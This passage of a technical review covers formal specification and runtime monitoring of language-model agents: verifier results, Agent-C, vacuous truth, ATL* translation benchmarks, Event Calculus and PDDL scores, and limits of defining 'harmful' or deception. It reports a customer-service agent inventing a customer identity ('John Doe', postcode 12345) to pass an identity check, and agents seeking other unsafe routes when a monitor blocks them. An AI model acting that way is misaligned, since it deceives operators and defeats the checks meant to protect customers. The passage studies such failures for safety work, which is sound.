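The share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. The review nevertheless summarises the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The verifier's clearest drawback was that designs using one consumed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

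The 94 per cent figure is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier rejected for only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the shop. The most common violation there was inventing a customer's identity. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this. Under its prompt, the verifier had to approve every tool that searches for customer data, so it would have let this call through. The 94 per cent may therefore cover only the kinds of violation that the verifier had instructions to reject.

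Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents looking for other unsafe routes when a monitor blocks the first. But the "John Doe" run used the design without a verifier, so nothing had blocked the agent. Runs with a rejection but no technical error also succeeded almost as often as runs with neither (18.7 versus 21.3 per cent), although many of these successes broke a rule.

Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier in a tool call has appeared in the results of an earlier call. This is a safety property, so a monitor could detect each violation when the agent makes the call, but they have not tested the check.

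Monitors can achieve better results when they help the agent find a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces temporal rules while the language model writes a tool call and steers it towards a compliant one. In shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task score from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

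## Tests of whether formulas capture what was meant

Agent-C's 100 per cent compliance shows that the agent obeyed every formula the tool enforced, but not that those formulas express what their writers meant. Proofs have the same limit, because a checker verifies a system only against the formula it is given, even if that formula is wrong.

Experts make such mistakes too. The cyberattack formula covers only server 1, and the cart formula, as printed, allows the pole to fall in one direction. Both formulas are well formed, so a model checker cannot flag either.

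### A trigger that never occurs

Suppose we want robot B to follow robot A through the corridor, and we write G (*a* → F *b*), "whenever A is across, B gets across at some point". If both robots follow the cautious rule described earlier, they stay in Start forever, where *a* is false. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false (logicians call this vacuous truth), so the formula holds at every step and the checker reports success, even though neither robot moves.

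We can detect vacuous truth by replacing the second half of the formula with *false* and checking again. The new formula, G (*a* → *false*), means that A never gets across. If it is also true, the original formula is true only because its trigger never occurs. Adding the requirement F *a*, which means that A eventually gets across, rules out the idle robots.

A coalition may be able to satisfy a conditional formula by preventing its trigger. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) use the formula ⟨⟨*Machine*⟩⟩ G (*paid* → *ticket_printed*) to show language models the correct syntax in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*. A ticket machine with a broken printer satisfies this formula if it can refuse every payment. A better trigger would be an event the machine cannot prevent, such as a customer offering a coin. The formula ⟨⟨*Machine*⟩⟩ G (*coin_offered*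 → F *ticket_printed*) is false if the printer is broken and a customer may offer a coin.

### "Will" in place of "can"

"The robots can both get across" is written ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (*a* ∧ *b*), while "the robots will both get across" is AF (*a* ∧ *b*). The unrestricted corridor satisfies the first formula but violates the second, because both robots may wait forever. If we meant "can" but wrote the formula for "will", the checker would report a fault that doesn't exist.

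The opposite mismatch cannot occur with these two formulas, because if every path leads to the goal, the robots can guarantee reaching it whatever they do. But negating the formulas reverses this implication, and confusing "can" with "will" may then hide a real fault. Suppose an intruder faces a door that still has its factory password. At each step the intruder may try the password, which opens the door, or wait. The requirement "the intruder cannot get in" is ¬⟨⟨*intruder*⟩⟩ F *inside*, which is false. Replacing "can" with "will" gives ¬AF *inside*, which is true because the intruder might wait forever. The checker would therefore approve a door that anyone who knows the factory password can open.

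### From English to ATL\*

Aruta and colleagues found this confusion in language models. Before training on the task, small models often wrote CTL formulas such as AF *p* where the requirement needed a coalition operator.

For the study, two experts wrote 1,100 requirements in English, each with a translation into ATL or ATL\*. Three annotators reviewed them, and the researchers treated no comment on an entry as approval. Some requirements leave words out. When one ends with "and the rover can too", for example, the formula has to repeat for the rover the goal already stated for the drone. Others are ambiguous. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it together.

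In the corridor, "every robot can make sure that it gets across" is false if it means that each robot can do so alone, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *a* ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F *b*, but true if it means that the robots can do so as a team, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (*a* ∧ *b*). For such ambiguous sentences, a translation counted as correct only if it contained both formulas, and the user would still have to choose between them.

The researchers tested six models on 218 requirements. They first compared each translation with the experts' formula, ignoring differences in spacing and notation. If the two didn't match, another language model judged whether they had the same meaning. The table shows the share of translations counted as correct with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, since it agreed most closely with human experts.

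| Model | No examples in the prompt | Seven examples | Seven examples, after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 84.3% | – |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 29.8% | 46.3% | 84.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.5% | 41.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3B | 15.1% | 36.7% | 80.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 34.9% | 76.6% |

The best model got about one requirement in seven wrong. GPT-5.4 was correct on 68 per cent of the 31 ambiguous sentences and the trained Qwen-Coder-7B on 63 per cent, while both were correct on 88 per cent of the rest. The usual mistake was to give only one of the two readings or to merge them into a single formula.

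The scores depend heavily on the judge. Averaged over six judges, GPT-5.4 drops to 68.1 per cent and Qwen-Coder-7B to 73.1 per cent. Most of the difference comes from strict judges that rejected harmless name changes, such as *patient_discharged* for *discharged*. The judges also had instructions to reject some formulas logically equivalent to the right one, such as *true* U *p* for F *p*. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts on 81.8 per cent of 598 translations, a sample chosen to include many disputed cases.

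The experts were not always right either. Under one requirement, a request stays pending until the missing detail arrives, which is written *pending* U *supplied*. A model swapped the two sides of this "until" and of every other one in the requirement. All six judges rejected the translation, and one expert objected to it, but both experts accepted it after discussion. Such a swap can remove nearly all of a formula's meaning. In the corridor, swapping the sides of ¬*b* U *a* gives *a* U ¬*b*, which is true on every run, including those that end in a crash, because ¬*b* is already true at Start. This is a single case, but it shows that two experts can read a formula closely and still approve one that requires almost nothing.

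### Rules in the Event Calculus

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) tested translation into a different kind of formal language, the Event Calculus. Its rules state which events make a property start or stop holding, and the property persists in between. For example, a motion's status becomes "voting" when a member seconds it and remains so until the chair closes the ballot. A program can apply such rules to a stream of messages and report at any moment what each agent may or must do.

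The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 an introduction to the language, a list of possible events and a short English description of each concept. The seven applications included protocols for negotiation, voting and argument, as well as ship monitoring and medical guidelines. For the six applications with data, the researchers ran the models' rules and hand-written ones on the same events and compared the periods each set produced. In every case, at least one model's rules matched the hand-written ones perfectly or almost perfectly.

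This is a better test of meaning than a judge's opinion because it compares what the rules do, but it cannot reveal errors in situations missing from the data. The best model also varied by task. Claude was perfect on negotiation and voting, and GPT-5 was perfect on argument, so users without hand-written rules to compare against would not know which model to trust. The English descriptions were also very precise, with numbered conditions, so most of what the rules should be was already decided.

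Some of the errors were small in form but large in effect:

- **"Or" became "and".** In the argument protocol, a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects. Claude sometimes required both. Of the four possible combinations, three should let the concession take effect, but under Claude's rule only one does.
- **A rule was missing.** Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes when a new round begins, so old votes could count again.
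- **A property had an extra argument.** Some rules attached a merchant to an obligation that should have named only the consumer, the server and the goods. The periods were still right, but the program took much longer to compute them.

### Newer scores on a planning benchmark

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. The main figure they cite comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations were semantically correct. A PDDL problem lists objects, an initial state and a goal, and a planner searches for actions that lead from the initial state to the goal.

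GPT-4o translated 24.8 per cent of problems correctly without examples or extra training, and Gemma 2 27B translated 34.2 per cent correctly after training on the task. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4 per cent were solvable, so most of the wrong ones described a solvable problem different from the one in the text.

To check a translation, the benchmark turns it and the reference into graphs of objects and facts, adding any goal facts that the stated ones imply. For example, if there are three blocks and the goal puts block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, then block 3 must be on the table. The translation counts as correct if the two graphs match after some renaming of the objects. Many of GPT-4o's failures were format errors in which it declared object types in domains that have none. Its accuracy was much higher when Zuo and colleagues ignored these errors.

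Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to about 60 Planetarium problems per run and let each model revise its answer up to twice.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Revision explains little of this, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 93 per cent on their first attempts. The newer study's problems were probably smaller than those in the original test. Its comparable test sets averaged about 18 facts per problem, while about 80 per cent of problems in the full benchmark contain more than 40. But the newer problems were not trivial, since GPT-4.1-mini failed most of them without an example. The 2024 figures therefore no longer describe the best models on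 this task.

Results are less clear for planning problems with quantities and durations. Between 93 and 100 per cent of the translations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed every automatic check, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. A translation that differs from the reference can still be correct, and no test exists for whether two versions of such a problem are equivalent. One of the automatic checks was a language-model critic, and when Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13.

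Another way to avoid comparing formulas is to test the resulting plan. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write the rules of each planning domain as well as the problem. The plans worked in a simulator for 89.6 per cent of 106 problems. However, a faulty description can still produce a working plan, which matters more to someone who wants to prove a property of every run than to someone who needs one plan.

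### Defining the basic propositions

All these tests depend on the basic propositions being clear. A model checker must be given the truth value of each proposition in each state, and temporal logic provides no way to decide it. G ¬*harmful* is a correct formula, but it is useless until someone supplies a test for *harmful*.

In a narrow setting, even a word that expresses disapproval can have an exact test. The argument protocol defines an objectionable concession as one that is proper but not timely. A concession is proper if the other side has made a claim that the speaker has not yet accepted or rejected, and timely if it is the speaker's turn. A program can check both conditions from the record of messages.

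Harm in general has no such definition. We could list forbidden actions, such as deleting a customer's files, but the list would miss any harm that nobody thought of. We could also train a neural network to label states as harmful. The formula would then be about the network's labels, much as a "crash" in the parking game described earlier depended on which cell a classifier placed each car in.

The operator G requires a condition to hold at every step, so a single false alarm makes G ¬*harmful* false, and false alarms become more likely as runs get longer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, independently of each other. In a run of 100 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so the formula would be false for most such runs. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful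 messages, and a run whose only harmful message was missed could satisfy the formula.

Deception is harder still, because it depends on what the agent believes as well as what it does. The formula G ¬(*asserts_p* ∧ K*ᵢ* ¬*p*) forbids an agent to assert *p* when it knows that *p* is false. But the knowledge operator K*ᵢ* describes what follows from the agent's local state, which may differ from what the agent believes. If a language model's local state includes a long document that contradicts *p*, the model violates the formula even if asserting *p* was a careless mistake. An agent can also satisfy the formula while misleading someone with true statements.

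### Properties with exact tests

Many useful requirements do not need words like these. Access order, separation and freedom from deadlock can all be defined exactly. Checking "no data access before authentication" requires only a record of logins and reads. A program can check for deadlock by determining whether any agent has a permitted next step. The software's record determines who holds a lock, because an agent holds it exactly when the software lists it as the holder.

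Tests of physical quantities need a margin for measurement error. If two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically and each altimeter may be wrong by up to 25 feet, a measured difference of more than 150 feet is enough. The test is still exact if the error limits are right.

A precisely defined proposition can still differ from what its name suggests. If *auth* means only that the system accepted an identity, the customer-service agent that invented "John Doe" satisfied G (¬*auth* → ¬*access*) without establishing who the customer was. A stricter definition could require the name and postcode to appear in the customer's own messages, and a program can check that too.
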